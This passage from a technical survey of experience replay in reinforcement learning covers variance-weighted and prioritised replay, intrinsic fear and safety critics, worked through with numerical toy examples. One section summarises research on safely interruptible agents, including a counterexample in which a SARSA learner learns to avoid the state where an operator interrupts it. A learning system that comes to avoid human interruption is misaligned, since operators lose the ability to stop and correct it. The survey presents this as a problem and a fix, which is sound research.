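where b is the probability that, in the next state, an adversary takes control and picks the worst action. Beside a cliff, the worst action is to step off. If the best action there is worth 6 and stepping off is worth −12, then at b = 0.1 the cell is worth 4.2 instead of 6, and the learner has a reason to stay away from the edge even if it has never slipped. In this respect the method has an advantage over replay, which needs an accident on record. Klima and colleagues prove that their learner converges for a fixed b, and that it approaches the ordinary optimum as b goes to zero.

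But the pessimism applies only to the choice of the next action. The reward r enters the target unchanged, and the learner averages it over many updates. On the first grid, the random transitions keep their average immediate reward of +20, which would explain why Gaskett's method failed there. Heger's update would have registered the first −100 instead of averaging it with the other rewards.

The table shows how each method evaluates Risky as accidents become rarer, assuming at least one has occurred. Variance-weighted replay uses β = 5 and a replay share of one half, which is the smallest possible share at v = 0.5 if only Risky has any variance.

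| Method | Accidents 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Gaskett's method | 4.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Asymmetric errors, κ = 0.5 | −5.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Variance-weighted replay | −23.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| Heger's method | −50.0 | −50.0 | −50.0 |

Gaskett's method agrees with ordinary Q-learning throughout because the episode ends after one choice, leaving no next action to be pessimistic about. Variance-weighted replay behaves like a blend of ordinary Q-learning and Heger's method. This helps explain its success on both grids, because a fall or a loss of 100 dominates the replays of a state-action pair regardless of how often it happens.

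### The tests lie outside the theorem

Theorem 2 requires one pair to hold nearly all the variance. The first grid has several equally volatile transitions, so none of them can hold more than half. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this grid, and the result there doesn't confirm it.

The cliff world has a similar structure, since every step along the edge can end in a fall. If four cells lie beside the cliff and a slip sends the learner in a random direction, the reward variance from falls is about 3.5 for walking along the edge and about 10 for deliberately stepping off, because a slip occasionally saves the learner. No state-action pair accounts for more than about 12% of the variance due to falls. Almost half of the replays due to this variance are of stepping off the cliff, which the learner would avoid anyway.

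The rule may have worked on the first grid because replay has a stronger effect than the paper's formula implies. Suppose the grid has five random transitions, each making up 2% of real steps. Under the published formula, replay supplies one sixth of each transition's updates, which lowers the transition's average immediate reward across all its updates from +20 to 0. Correcting for how often the transition is visited raises replay's share to 91% and lowers the average to about −89.

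When the theorem's condition does not hold, the rule can make the learner less safe. Suppose a state has two actions that both pay +100 or −100. Action A loses 40% of the time and averages +20, while action B loses 5% of the time and averages +90. An ordinary learner chooses B. Under the variance-weighted rule, A receives 83% of the replays and B 17%, and at β = 5 every replay is of a loss.

Suppose v is 0.5, the learner makes 10% of its choices at random, and it prefers A, perhaps because it had an early loss with B. Its many real tries of A partly offset the replays, and the value of A is about −36. It rarely tries B, so replayed losses make up 77% of the updates to B, whose value is about −56. The learner therefore continues to prefer A and loses eight times as often as it would with B. If it had started out preferring B, it would have continued to prefer B.

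### Rare outcomes and false readings

The rule ignores how often each recorded reward occurred. At β = 5, it gives a reward about 148 times the weight of one that is one point higher, so the replays of a pair contain little except its worst recorded reward. This effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer of the first grid divided all rewards by 1,000 and left β unchanged, the reward that was originally −100 would make up only 73% of the replays of a random transition.

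The learner refuses Risky once accidents make up more than 2/15 of its training samples. If replayed accidents alone exceed that share, it refuses Risky however rare real accidents are. At v = 0.5, replayed accidents make up at least half of the samples, so one recorded accident is enough as long as it can still be replayed. If accidents happen once in a million tries, the learner gives up about eight million points of reward for each accident it avoids.

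Some designers would accept that trade-off to prevent a disaster that must never happen, but they would still have to make sure the recorded rewards are correct. Suppose a faulty sensor records −10,000 once for Safe, among 999 correct readings of +2. The recorded variance of Safe rises to about 100,000, against 324 for Risky, so Safe receives 99.7% of the replays, nearly all of them of the false reading. Its value falls to about −5,000 or lower, and the learner switches to Risky. Ordinary Q-learning would eventually dilute the error with correct readings, but variance-weighted replay keeps repeating it until the buffer discards it.

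### Delayed harm

The rule uses only the variance of immediate rewards, so it misses delayed harm. The cliff test could not reveal this weakness if the −12 reward comes with the slip that causes the fall, as is usual in cliff worlds. If a slip instead led to a ledge with a reward of 0, and every action on the ledge then gave −12, falls would add no reward variance to any state-action pair, so the rule would not favor replaying them.

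A natural fix is to use the variance of the whole target, r + γ max Q(s′, ·). The earlier action has an immediate reward of 0 but leads, one time in ten, to a state with a certain loss of 50. If the episode otherwise ends and γ = 0.9, the action's targets are 0 and −45, with a variance of about 182, so the rule would now replay it. Because the rule chooses uniformly among recorded next states, half of these replays would lead to the bad state. The preference for low rewards would not raise that share, since both outcomes have the same immediate reward.

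The repair also complicates the theory, because the sampling probabilities would then depend on the Q-values, which themselves depend on the sampling. A proof could no longer rely only on the recorded reward variances settling. It would have to show that the Q-values and the sampling probabilities converge together.

No one appears to have published a replication of the two grid tests or applied the variance-weighted rule in later work. The similarly named *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with a different quantity, the variance of the gradient estimates that a learner uses to improve its policy. Its method selects past samples to reduce that variance.

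## Prioritised experience replay: a sampling bias that is meant to be corrected

Prioritised experience replay biases the training samples to speed up learning, but it is meant to produce the same Q-values as uniform sampling. It is far more widely used than variance-weighted replay, which biases the samples to change the learned policy.

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) motivates the method with a chain of n states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode, and only the end of the chain gives a reward. A random sequence of actions reaches the end with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the buffer contains almost nothing but failures, and a learner that samples uniformly spends nearly all its updates on them. In the paper's comparison, a learner that always replayed whichever transition most reduced the overall error needed exponentially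 fewer updates than the uniform learner.

### The rule and its correction

A real learner can't know in advance which transition will help most. Schaul and colleagues used the temporal-difference error δ as a stand-in, which is the gap between a transition's target and the current Q-value. The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

where the small constant ε keeps transitions with no error from disappearing. The exponent α, which has nothing to do with the step size of the same name, sets the strength of the preference. At α = 0 sampling is uniform, and at α = 1 it is proportional to the error.

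Sampling transitions at random, with a preference for large errors, reduces several problems that Schaul and colleagues list with the simpler rule of always replaying the transition with the largest error. Under that rule, a transition that starts with a small error may never be replayed, because the learner updates a stored error only when it replays the transition. Random rewards produce large errors that no amount of learning removes. The learner also overfits to the few transitions it keeps replaying.

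Prioritised replay is a form of outcome reweighting, because two transitions from the same state-action pair can have different errors. Suppose Risky pays +10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, and its Q-value is at the true mean of +4. An ordinary outcome then has an error of 6 and an accident has an error of 54. At α = 1, the learner is nine times as likely to draw a given accident as a given ordinary outcome, so accidents make up half of the Risky samples. With the usual Q-learning update, the Q-value would immediately start to fall.

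Schaul and colleagues recognised that prioritising changes the solution to which the estimates converge. They therefore multiply each update by an importance weight,

wᵢ = ( 1/N · 1/P(i) )^β

where N is the number of stored transitions. (This β is unrelated to the one in the variance-weighted rule.) At β = 1 the weight cancels the uneven sampling completely. In practice, they divide all weights by the largest one, so that weights only ever shrink an update, and they raise β in a straight line from a starting value to 1 at the end of training. Their reasoning was that the policy and the targets keep changing for most of training anyway, so a small bias probably does little harm until the values are close to settling.

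*Prioritized Experience Replay* uses α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4 for sampling in proportion to the error. Prioritised replay beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 Atari games. The scheme is still in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same rule and raises β to 1 in the same way.

### Sampling rules as loss functions

While β is below 1, the effect of the sampling bias depends on the loss function, which turns an error into a penalty for the learner to minimise. The squared loss, ½δ², has gradient δ, so each update is proportional to the error, as in tabular Q-learning. The absolute loss, |δ|, produces updates of the same size whatever the error.

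Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that a change of sampling rule and a change of loss can have identical average effects. The expected gradient is a sum over transitions of the sampling probability times the gradient. Doubling the probability of a transition therefore does the same, on average, as doubling its gradient. Non-uniform sampling with one loss matches uniform sampling with another whenever, for every transition,

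gradient of the uniform loss = (priority / average priority) × gradient of the non-uniform loss

Outcome reweighting moves the fixed point of the usual Q-learning update, but a suitable loss can cancel the shift. For example, sampling in proportion to |δ| with the absolute loss has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as uniform sampling with the squared loss. When the estimate for Risky is at its true mean of +4, half of the samples are accidents and half are ordinary outcomes. Every update under the absolute loss moves the estimate by the same distance, so the two halves cancel and the estimate stays at +4, even though accidents are five times as common in the samples as in the environment.

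This combination also makes learning less noisy. With uniform sampling and the squared loss, the gradient for Risky at +4 has a size of 6 in most updates and 54 in the rest, and its variance is 324. With the prioritised version, scaled to the same average, the size is always 10.8 and the variance is about 117. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the absolute loss with matching priorities has the lowest variance of all combinations of loss and sampling rule with the same expected gradient. Non-uniform sampling can therefore help without adding bias, provided the designer chooses the loss to match.

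Prioritised replay as Schaul and colleagues defined it doesn't match the two in this way. For a loss |δ|^τ/τ, three factors determine how strongly a transition pulls on the Q-value. The sampling rule contributes |δ|^α, the importance weight contributes |δ|^(−αβ), and the gradient contributes |δ|^(τ−1). Their product is the gradient of a loss with the power

τ + α − αβ

under uniform sampling. The proof assumes that the stored errors are up to date and that ε is zero.

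The learner estimates the mean only when the loss raises the error to the power of 2. A Q-value settles where the pull from outcomes above it balances the pull from outcomes below it. With the squared loss, each outcome's pull is proportional to its distance from the Q-value, so the balance point is the mean. With the absolute loss, every outcome pulls equally hard, so the balance point is the median, with half of the outcomes on each side. At powers above 2, the pull grows faster than the distance, so rare, distant outcomes affect the Q-value more than they would affect the mean. At powers between 1 and 2, they affect it less.

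### Risky and Safe under a partial correction

For Risky, the balance at power m is

0.9 (10 − Q)^(m−1) = 0.1 (Q + 50)^(m−1)

With the squared loss, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the power is 2 + 0.6 − 0.24 = 2.36, and the equation gives Q ≈ 0.05 for the risky action. Safe always gives a reward of +2, so the learner picks Safe, although nobody designed it to be cautious. At Q ≈ 0.05, the error of an accident is about five times that of an ordinary outcome. The sampling rule therefore makes a stored accident 2.6 times as likely to be drawn as a stored ordinary outcome, and the importance weight reduces its total influence to 1.8 times that of an ordinary outcome. The learner would switch to the risky action if this ratio fell below about 1.4.

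With the absolute loss, the same settings give a power of 1.36 and a value of about 9.87. The learner picks Risky and gives the accidents almost no weight.

Deep Q-learning usually uses a third option, the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that. The table shows the value of Risky under each loss, with α = 0.6.

| Loss | Uniform sampling, or β = 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0 |
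|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 4.0 | 0.05 | −2.1 |
| Absolute | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Huber | 9.9 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

In every row, prioritising moves the value towards the rare outcome. With the squared loss, this moves it away from the true mean. With the other two losses, the value starts far above the mean, and prioritising brings it slightly closer. Full correction with importance weights undoes this small improvement, because it restores the estimate the loss would give under uniform sampling, which is the mean only for the squared loss. A learner with the Huber loss would value Risky at 9.9 even with uniform sampling. Schaul and colleagues also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 in their Atari experiments, so a reward of −50 counted the same as a reward of −1.

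The learner's choice also depends on the schedule for β. With the squared loss and α = 0.6, it prefers Safe until β reaches about 0.71. If β rises steadily from 0.4 to 1, a learner whose values keep up with the schedule would switch to Risky just over halfway through training. A designer who tested the policy or stopped training before that point would get a more cautious policy than the full run would produce.

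The squared-loss bias can also make a learner take risks, so it is not a safety feature. If the signs are reversed, the gamble pays −10 nine times in ten and +50 otherwise, for a mean of −4, and the alternative always pays −2. An ordinary learner takes the certain −2. At a power of 2.36, the learner values the gamble at about −0.05 and takes it. With the absolute loss, it values the gamble at −9.87 and turns it down. The settings that made the learner avoid a rare accident now make it pursue a rare large reward, because the error measures only how far an outcome lies from the estimate, not whether it is good or bad. Deliberate steering avoids this by explicitly favouring low rewards.

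The bias is also weak where accidents are very rare. If Risky went wrong once in a thousand tries, its true mean would be 9.94, and the estimate under squared loss with a power of 2.36 would be about 9.63. The accident would lower the estimate by about six times as much as it should, but that is still far too little to change the choice. However high the power, the estimated value of Risky never falls below −20, the midpoint between its two outcomes.

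### The same bias on benchmarks

Fujimoto and colleagues blame the bias towards outliers for prioritised replay's poor results in continuous control, where standard algorithms use the squared loss. They added prioritised replay to one of these algorithms, TD3, and ran ten trials on each of five simulated robots. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the average return fell from about 6,440 to 5,630.

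The corrected version uses the Huber loss and gives every transition a priority of at least 1, so that sampling is uniform among small errors, where the loss is squared. This keeps every power in the equivalent loss at or below 2. On the humanoid task, the corrected version raised the average return to about 7,860. Uniform sampling with the equivalent loss did as well, at about 8,270, and the two showed no meaningful difference on any of the five tasks. The improvement here came from the loss, and prioritising contributed little. Choosing the right transitions did help on Atari, where the corrected sampling rule beat the original in nine of ten games, while uniform sampling with the equivalent loss did worse than the original in six.

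The correction that produces these gains in average return also affects how much weight accidents get. With α = 0.4, the value that Fujimoto and colleagues used in continuous control, the corrected version would estimate the value of Risky at about 9.4. They argue that estimating something closer to the median may be reasonable in deep reinforcement learning, because the median is robust to outliers and the targets are unreliable estimates. That is a good argument when the outliers are errors in the network's predictions, but when they are real accidents, the learner disregards the events that a safety-minded designer cares about.

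### What uniform replay guarantees

With the squared loss and a full correction, prioritised replay has the same fixed point as uniform replay, which is the true optimum when values are stored in a table. Szlak and Shamir prove a bound on the learning time of uniform replay that depends on a coverage constant c between 0 and 1. The learner must visit all n state-action pairs within every n/c iterations, where an iteration is either a real step or a replay. Replays use up iterations without visiting new pairs, so with M replays after every K real steps, c is at most K/(M + K). In Schaul and colleagues' Atari experiments, the learner replayed each transition eight times on average. The same ratio in a table would limit c to 1/9.

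The bound contains the factor

(3n/c)^[ (2/(1 − γ)) · ln(D₀/ε₁) ]

where D₀ is an upper limit on the initial error and ε₁ is the accuracy the designer wants. At γ = 0.9, getting within a tenth of D₀ makes the exponent about 46, so halving c multiplies the bound by more than ten trillion. A factor of this size must owe more to the worst-case analysis than to replay itself.

Szlak and Shamir also measured the effect of heavier replay in two 20-by-20-cell mazes, with 100 runs per setting. More replay increased the total number of updates before the learner converged, but reduced the number of real steps, which are the only ones that can do damage.

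A second test compared two schedules, each with 250,000 replays among 750,000 iterations. One replayed 50 transitions at regular intervals throughout, and the other started with very small batches and increased them as the record grew. The increasing schedule produced policies that reached the goal more often. This fits the theory, since the recorded frequencies are least accurate early in training. The frequency of a rare accident is among the last to become reliable.

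### Rare transitions

Szlak and Shamir constructed a class of environments to show that replay can beat ordinary Q-learning, which the convergence bound doesn't show. In these environments, an important transition is rare. Each environment has two parts, connected only through one state in each. From either of these states, the learner moves to the other part with a small probability, and everything else is deterministic. To value any action correctly, the learner has to combine information from both parts.

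The crossing probability is set so low that the learner crosses fewer than twice, on average, during the whole training run. Ordinary Q-learning passes information back by one transition per update. After a single crossing, the learner has information about the other side, but it rarely or never returns to pass that information back through the first part. With probability at least one half, at least one Q-value is therefore still wrong at the end by half the minimum gap between the optimal values of an isolated part and those of the whole environment. Also with probability at least one half, the record by then covers every state and action, and a period of replay after the real steps brings the Q-values as close to the optimum as the designer wants.

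A rare accident is like the crossing, and replay can carry its consequences back to the decisions that led to it. But the theorem assumes that the learner replays transitions at frequencies similar to those in the real environment. It guarantees that information about a rare event spreads through the table, but not that the learner estimates the event's frequency accurately. A record with one or two crossings gives only a rough estimate of that frequency, so the designer needs another source for it.

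### When non-uniform sampling pays

Two recent studies suggest that the benefit of non-uniform sampling depends on how much the learner replays and on how noisy the environment is.

Korniak and colleagues separate three properties of a replay scheme. Replay volume is the number of transitions the learner replays per real step. Expected recency is the average position of the sampled transitions in the buffer, from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. Entropy measures how widely the sampling probabilities are spread. Their own rule increases the sampling probability smoothly with recency. In a full buffer, the probability doubles with every tenth of the buffer, so the newest transition is about a thousand times as likely to be sampled as the oldest.

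Experiments on 13 simulated humanoid tasks varied the replay volume by changing the number of updates per step and the batch size. The proposed rule outperformed uniform sampling only as the volume fell. In a system that collects experience from many simulations in parallel, where the volume is very low, it learned up to 1.35 times as fast as uniform sampling, while prioritising by error did no better than uniform. Recency alone doesn't explain the gains. Among three rules with the same expected recency of about 0.85, the one with the lowest entropy did worse than uniform sampling, and the one with the highest did best.

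None of these experiments counted accidents. When values are stored in a table, favouring recent transitions is in principle harmless, because a transition's age usually has nothing to do with whether it was an accident, so the outcomes of each state-action pair keep their true proportions on average. In any single run, however, the learner relies on fewer records. Under the smooth rule, the oldest tenth of a full buffer supplies only about 0.1% of the samples, so an accident recorded there has almost no influence if the learner has since taken the same action many times without harm. An accident can instead have a large influence if the learner stops taking the action afterwards, because the accident is then the newest record of that action.

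Schaul and colleagues had already noted that random outcomes produce large errors forever. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness. In one test, five actions had the same average reward of 2, but the spread of rewards ranged from about 0.1 to about 2 across the actions. A learner that prioritised by error kept replaying the noisiest actions, even when its estimates for them were already good, and neglected the most predictable one.

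Their alternative separates uncertainty that more data would remove from randomness that will always remain. The priority of a transition is

½ ln( 1 + removable uncertainty / remaining randomness )

An ensemble of ten predictors estimates both quantities, and each predictor learns a whole distribution of returns. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, the median score was higher than with error-based priorities, including when an otherwise identical ensemble used them.

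This moves replays away from state-action pairs with erratic rewards, the opposite of what variance-weighted replay does. Within a pair, though, the new priority is still higher for surprising outcomes, because Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include the squared distance between a transition's target and the current estimate in the removable uncertainty. Suppose the ensemble has learned Risky perfectly, with a mean of +4 and a variance of 324. An accident then has a squared distance of 2,916 and a priority of about 1.15, while an ordinary outcome has a squared distance of 36 and a priority of 0.05. Before the exponent α reduces the difference, the learner is 22 times as likely to draw a given accident as a given ordinary outcome, compared with 9 times under the plain error, so the method needs importance weights at least as much as the one it replaces.

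## Replaying rare accidents to a neural network

Reweighting state-action pairs doesn't change the fixed point of tabular Q-learning, but it can change what a neural network learns, because the network's Q-values share parameters. Unlike a table, a network can also lose what it learned from an accident once it stops training on that accident.

### Interruptions and the tabular learner

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a case in which heavily biased data leave the learned policy unchanged. They wanted a human operator to be able to stop a learning robot repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

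In one example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the learner treats these shutdowns as part of the environment, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot has more reason to stay inside.

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. The operator imposes an action, and the learner records it as if it had chosen that action. Interruptions change which state-action pairs the learner visits, but not the outcomes of each action. They prove that tabular Q-learning still learns the policy that would be optimal without interruptions, provided that it tries every state-action pair infinitely often.

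Even very frequent interruptions can satisfy this condition. Suppose that on the n-th visit to a state with two actions, the learner chooses at random with probability 1/√n, and an interruption takes effect with probability at most 1 − 1/√n. Each action is then taken with probability at least 1/(2n). These probabilities sum to infinity, but so slowly that the expected number of tries of each action over the first million visits may be only about seven.

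SARSA lacks this property because the next action in its update may be an imposed one. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the learner can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to a second state. There it would earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action that has a reward of 0. At γ = 0.5, the second route is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay in the first state, where it is not interrupted. Replacing the imposed action in the update with one drawn from the learner's own policy fixes this.

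Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to solve the problem by deleting interrupted episodes from the record is likely to introduce a bias. A short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives an example. Action *a* is worth γ/3 and action *b* is worth γ/2, so *b* is better. Taking *a* sometimes leads to a state where the operator always interrupts. Deleting those episodes leaves only the better outcomes of *a*, which raises its estimated value to 2γ/3. The learner then switches to *a* and reaches the interrupted state more often. Deleting the episodes is outcome reweighting, so it misleads even a tabular learner.

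### What shared parameters change

Suppose a delivery robot can either take a shortcut or wait. The shortcut is worth +4 on a dry floor and −20 on a wet one, and waiting is worth 0. Suppose also that the learner has only one parameter for the shortcut, so it has to give the shortcut the same value on both floors. With the squared loss, this value settles at the average over the training samples,

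(1 − x) · 4 + x · (−20) = 4 − 24x

where x is the share of samples that come from wet floors. Once x exceeds 1/6, the shortcut looks worse than waiting on both floors.

If the floor is wet 5% of the time, uniform replay gives the shortcut a value of 2.8. The robot takes it everywhere and earns an average of 2.8 per choice. Sampling the wet-floor transitions more than 3.8 times as often raises x above 1/6, and the robot then waits everywhere and earns nothing. Pair reweighting prevents the accidents but also stops the harmless trips. The best policy, which takes the shortcut only on dry floors, would earn 3.8.

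Most networks can distinguish the two situations at least partly. A simple model of this has a common value c and a difference d, so the shortcut is worth c + d on a dry floor and c − d on a wet one. The learner minimises

(1 − x)(c + d − 4)² + x(c − d + 20)² + 1.5d²

where the last term stands for a network's tendency to treat similar inputs alike.

| Share of wet-floor samples | Value on a dry floor | Value on a wet floor | Robot takes the shortcut |
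|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.9 | +0.2 | on both floors |
| 20% | +0.6 | −6.5 | only on dry floors |
| 50% | −3.2 | −12.8 | on neither floor |

With uniform replay, the many dry-floor samples make the network underestimate the danger of the wet floor. Moderate oversampling corrects this, and the robot chooses correctly on both floors when x is between about 5.4% and 25%. Above that range, the robot becomes too cautious on the dry floor. Without the last term, the learner would find both true values at any share, as a table would. The right amount of oversampling therefore depends on how strongly the network links the two situations, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

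Interruptions can also mislead such a learner. If an operator stops the robot from taking the shortcut on almost every wet floor, the learner gets few samples of the shortcut on wet floors. In the one-parameter learner, the shortcut's value then rises towards +4, and the robot would take the shortcut on wet floors whenever the operator failed to step in. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only finite tables.

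### How a network forgets accidents

The share of accidents in the training data also changes as the policy improves. Suppose early training happened to include many wet floors, so the one-parameter robot learned to wait everywhere. It now takes the shortcut only in occasional random tries, 5% of them on wet floors. As new transitions overwrite the old ones, x falls back to 5%, the shortcut's value rises to 2.8, and the robot starts having accidents again. If the values were stored in a table, the wet-floor entry would stay near −20, because updates from dry floors don't affect it.

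Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that deep Q-networks (Q-learners that use a neural network) repeat disastrous mistakes because accidents become rare in their replay buffers. A large negative reward stops affecting the updates once the last accident leaves the buffer. Keeping every transition only delays the problem. If 1,000 accidents make up 0.1% of a million stored transitions, they make up about 0.001% after another hundred million transitions without an accident.

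Adventure Seeker is a small test built to demonstrate this. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the position by 0.01 left or right, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is higher near the top of the hill, on the right, but going past either edge ends the episode in a catastrophe. A deep Q-network quickly learned to avoid the edges. With further training, however, it started moving right from every position and fell off the edge. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, the network kept having catastrophes at a constant rate.

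### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues proposed a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm copies the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model contains equal numbers of states from the two buffers. The danger buffer keeps every state it receives, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

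The Q-learner still samples its own replay buffer uniformly, but the algorithm subtracts λF(s′) from its target, where s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The biased sampling therefore affects the policy only through this penalty. A designer needs little prior knowledge to use the method, since it only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but the fear model can't learn anything until the learner has had some catastrophes.

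On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The method also did far better than an ordinary deep Q-network on Cart-Pole, although a short fear radius worked in some runs and failed in others. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate values helped the learner. They settled on a radius of 20.

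They also tested three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the method increased reward and reduced the number of catastrophes. In Freeway, the ordinary learner never scored within the time limit, while the learner with intrinsic fear made rapid progress. In Seaquest, the learner with intrinsic fear earned more reward but lost lives about as often as the ordinary learner.

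Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states preferentially when updating the Q-network. They report that this did not improve on the ordinary network, and suggest that the method needs the notion of a danger zone. This is only weak evidence against replaying accidents more often, because they give no sampling rates or results. The failed Cart-Pole runs suggest why it did not help. Just before the pole falls, every action leads to failure, so learning the values there more accurately changes no decision. The agent needs to learn about earlier states, where its actions can still prevent the fall, but a sampling rule that favours only the final transition does not replay those states more often.

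A theorem bounds how much reward the method can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, then a policy that is optimal under the fear penalty loses at most λε in average reward. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and the same ε, it is 0.4, a large part of the possible range. The theorem doesn't bound the number of catastrophes, and it assumes that the fear model is accurate. The bound is informative only if the best policy rarely comes near danger, so it is of little use where the dangerous action is also the most rewarding one on average.

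### What a risk of 0.5 means after oversampling

Training on batches of half danger states and half safe states distorts the fear model's probabilities. If a catastrophe occurs every 500 steps and the fear radius is 5, danger states make up 1% of all states but 50% of the training samples. Each danger state therefore has 50 times the influence it would have under uniform sampling, and each safe state has about half.

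Suppose 1% of the states in a group lead to a catastrophe, but all of them look identical to the network. Reweighting gives each dangerous state a weight of 50 and each safe state a weight of 0.505. The two kinds then have equal total influence, since 50 × 0.01 and 0.505 × 0.99 are both about 0.5. A network that fits the reweighted samples well therefore outputs a risk of 50%, although the true risk is 1%.

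More generally, let π be the true share of danger states and q their share in each batch. By Bayes' rule, oversampling multiplies the odds of danger, the ratio of its probability to the probability of safety, by

k = [ q / (1 − q) ] × [ (1 − π) / π ]

which is 99 for π = 0.01 and q = 0.5. Dividing the odds by k recovers the true risk p from the network's output f:

p = f / ( f + k(1 − f) )

| Network's output | True risk |
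|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11% |
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

The correction does not change the order of the states, so it makes no difference to a designer who only needs to know which states are riskiest. It matters for a fear penalty, which depends on the size of the output. Without the correction, a state with a 1% risk receives a penalty of 0.5λ, and a state with a 50% risk receives 0.99λ. The second state is fifty times as risky but its penalty is only about twice as large, so the learner avoids mildly risky states too strongly relative to very dangerous ones.

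This may also be part of why the method works. At a danger share of 1%, the outputs between 0.1 and 0.5 in the better Cart-Pole runs would correspond to true risks between about 0.1% and 1%. Correcting them would make the early warnings much weaker unless the designer also increased λ. Lipton and colleagues don't correct the outputs or test how well they match actual risks. They prove that errors in the fear model reduce reward only slightly once the model has learned from enough samples, but they measure these errors on states weighted by how often the policy visits them, so the proof doesn't directly cover a model trained on balanced batches.

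A table of risk estimates would have the same distortion. The algorithm assigns states to the danger buffer according to what happened next, so the same state can appear in both buffers. Oversampling the danger buffer then overstates how often that state leads to bad outcomes. This is outcome reweighting again, applied to a risk estimate instead of a Q-value.

A designer can also apply the correction during training by giving each danger sample an importance weight of π/q and each safe sample a weight of (1 − π)/(1 − q). In this example, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. Every batch still contains danger states, which helps prevent forgetting, but the network learns the true probabilities.

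Both corrections require a current estimate of π. If the policy improves until danger states make up only 0.1% of real steps, an output of 0.5 under half-and-half sampling corresponds to a risk of 0.1%. The designer can estimate π by counting labels in recent experience, but the estimate is rough when accidents are few. Labels in the danger buffer can also become outdated, because a state from which an early policy always crashed may be harmless under the present policy. No single factor k can correct the resulting errors, because they differ from state to state.

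### Separate buffers in current systems

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses separate buffers to train a simulated four-legged robot. The safety critic is a group of five networks that each predict whether the robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over the next several time steps. For a cautious estimate, the method averages the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions (two of the five).

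One buffer holds transitions followed by a failure within this horizon, and the other holds the rest. Each batch contains 80% unsafe and 20% safe samples because, as in Lipton and colleagues' work, failures become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained mostly on safe samples would forget them.

As with intrinsic fear, the biased samples train only the risk predictor. The policy learns from its own recent experience, and a separate filter changes any action that the critic predicts would reduce safety too quickly. An additional loss term trains the policy to choose actions close to the filtered ones. Any gain in safety therefore depends on the filter as well as the sampling.

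Ju and colleagues write that replaying unsafe samples helps keep the critic calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. But fixing the share of unsafe samples at 80% miscalibrates the critic unless its outputs are corrected. If unsafe states made up 1% of real steps, k would be 396, and a predicted failure probability of 0.5 would correspond to a true risk of about 0.25%. The training also gives less weight to failures further ahead, which reduces this distortion somewhat. Other parts of the loss push the output away from a pure probability, so the simple formula would correct it only approximately. Ju and colleagues don't report a correction or a calibration test.

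They test the robot on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes, and measure its average reward and how often it completes an episode. Their system generally completed more episodes than the same learner without a filter or with an earlier type of safety filter. They also compared prediction horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that 25 steps, or half a second, was the best compromise. Longer horizons made the critic harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

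Another comparison replaced the critic with a predictor in the style of SafeFall, an earlier method that detects when a humanoid robot is about to fall. On flat ground, the new critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a failure, against 12 for SafeFall. It misclassified unsafe episodes as safe less often (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). Ju and colleagues also report an accuracy of about 62% for both predictors. This is hard to reconcile with the error rates, because a critic that misclassifies 8% of unsafe episodes and 7% of safe ones should be more than 90% accurate. The accuracy and error rates presumably measure different things.

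These experiments vary the horizon, the critic's inputs and the type of predictor, but none compares the 80/20 batches with another ratio or a single buffer, so they don't isolate the effect of the sampling. The extra false alarms are to be expected if the critic overestimates risk, but the cautious averaging and the different labels could also cause them.

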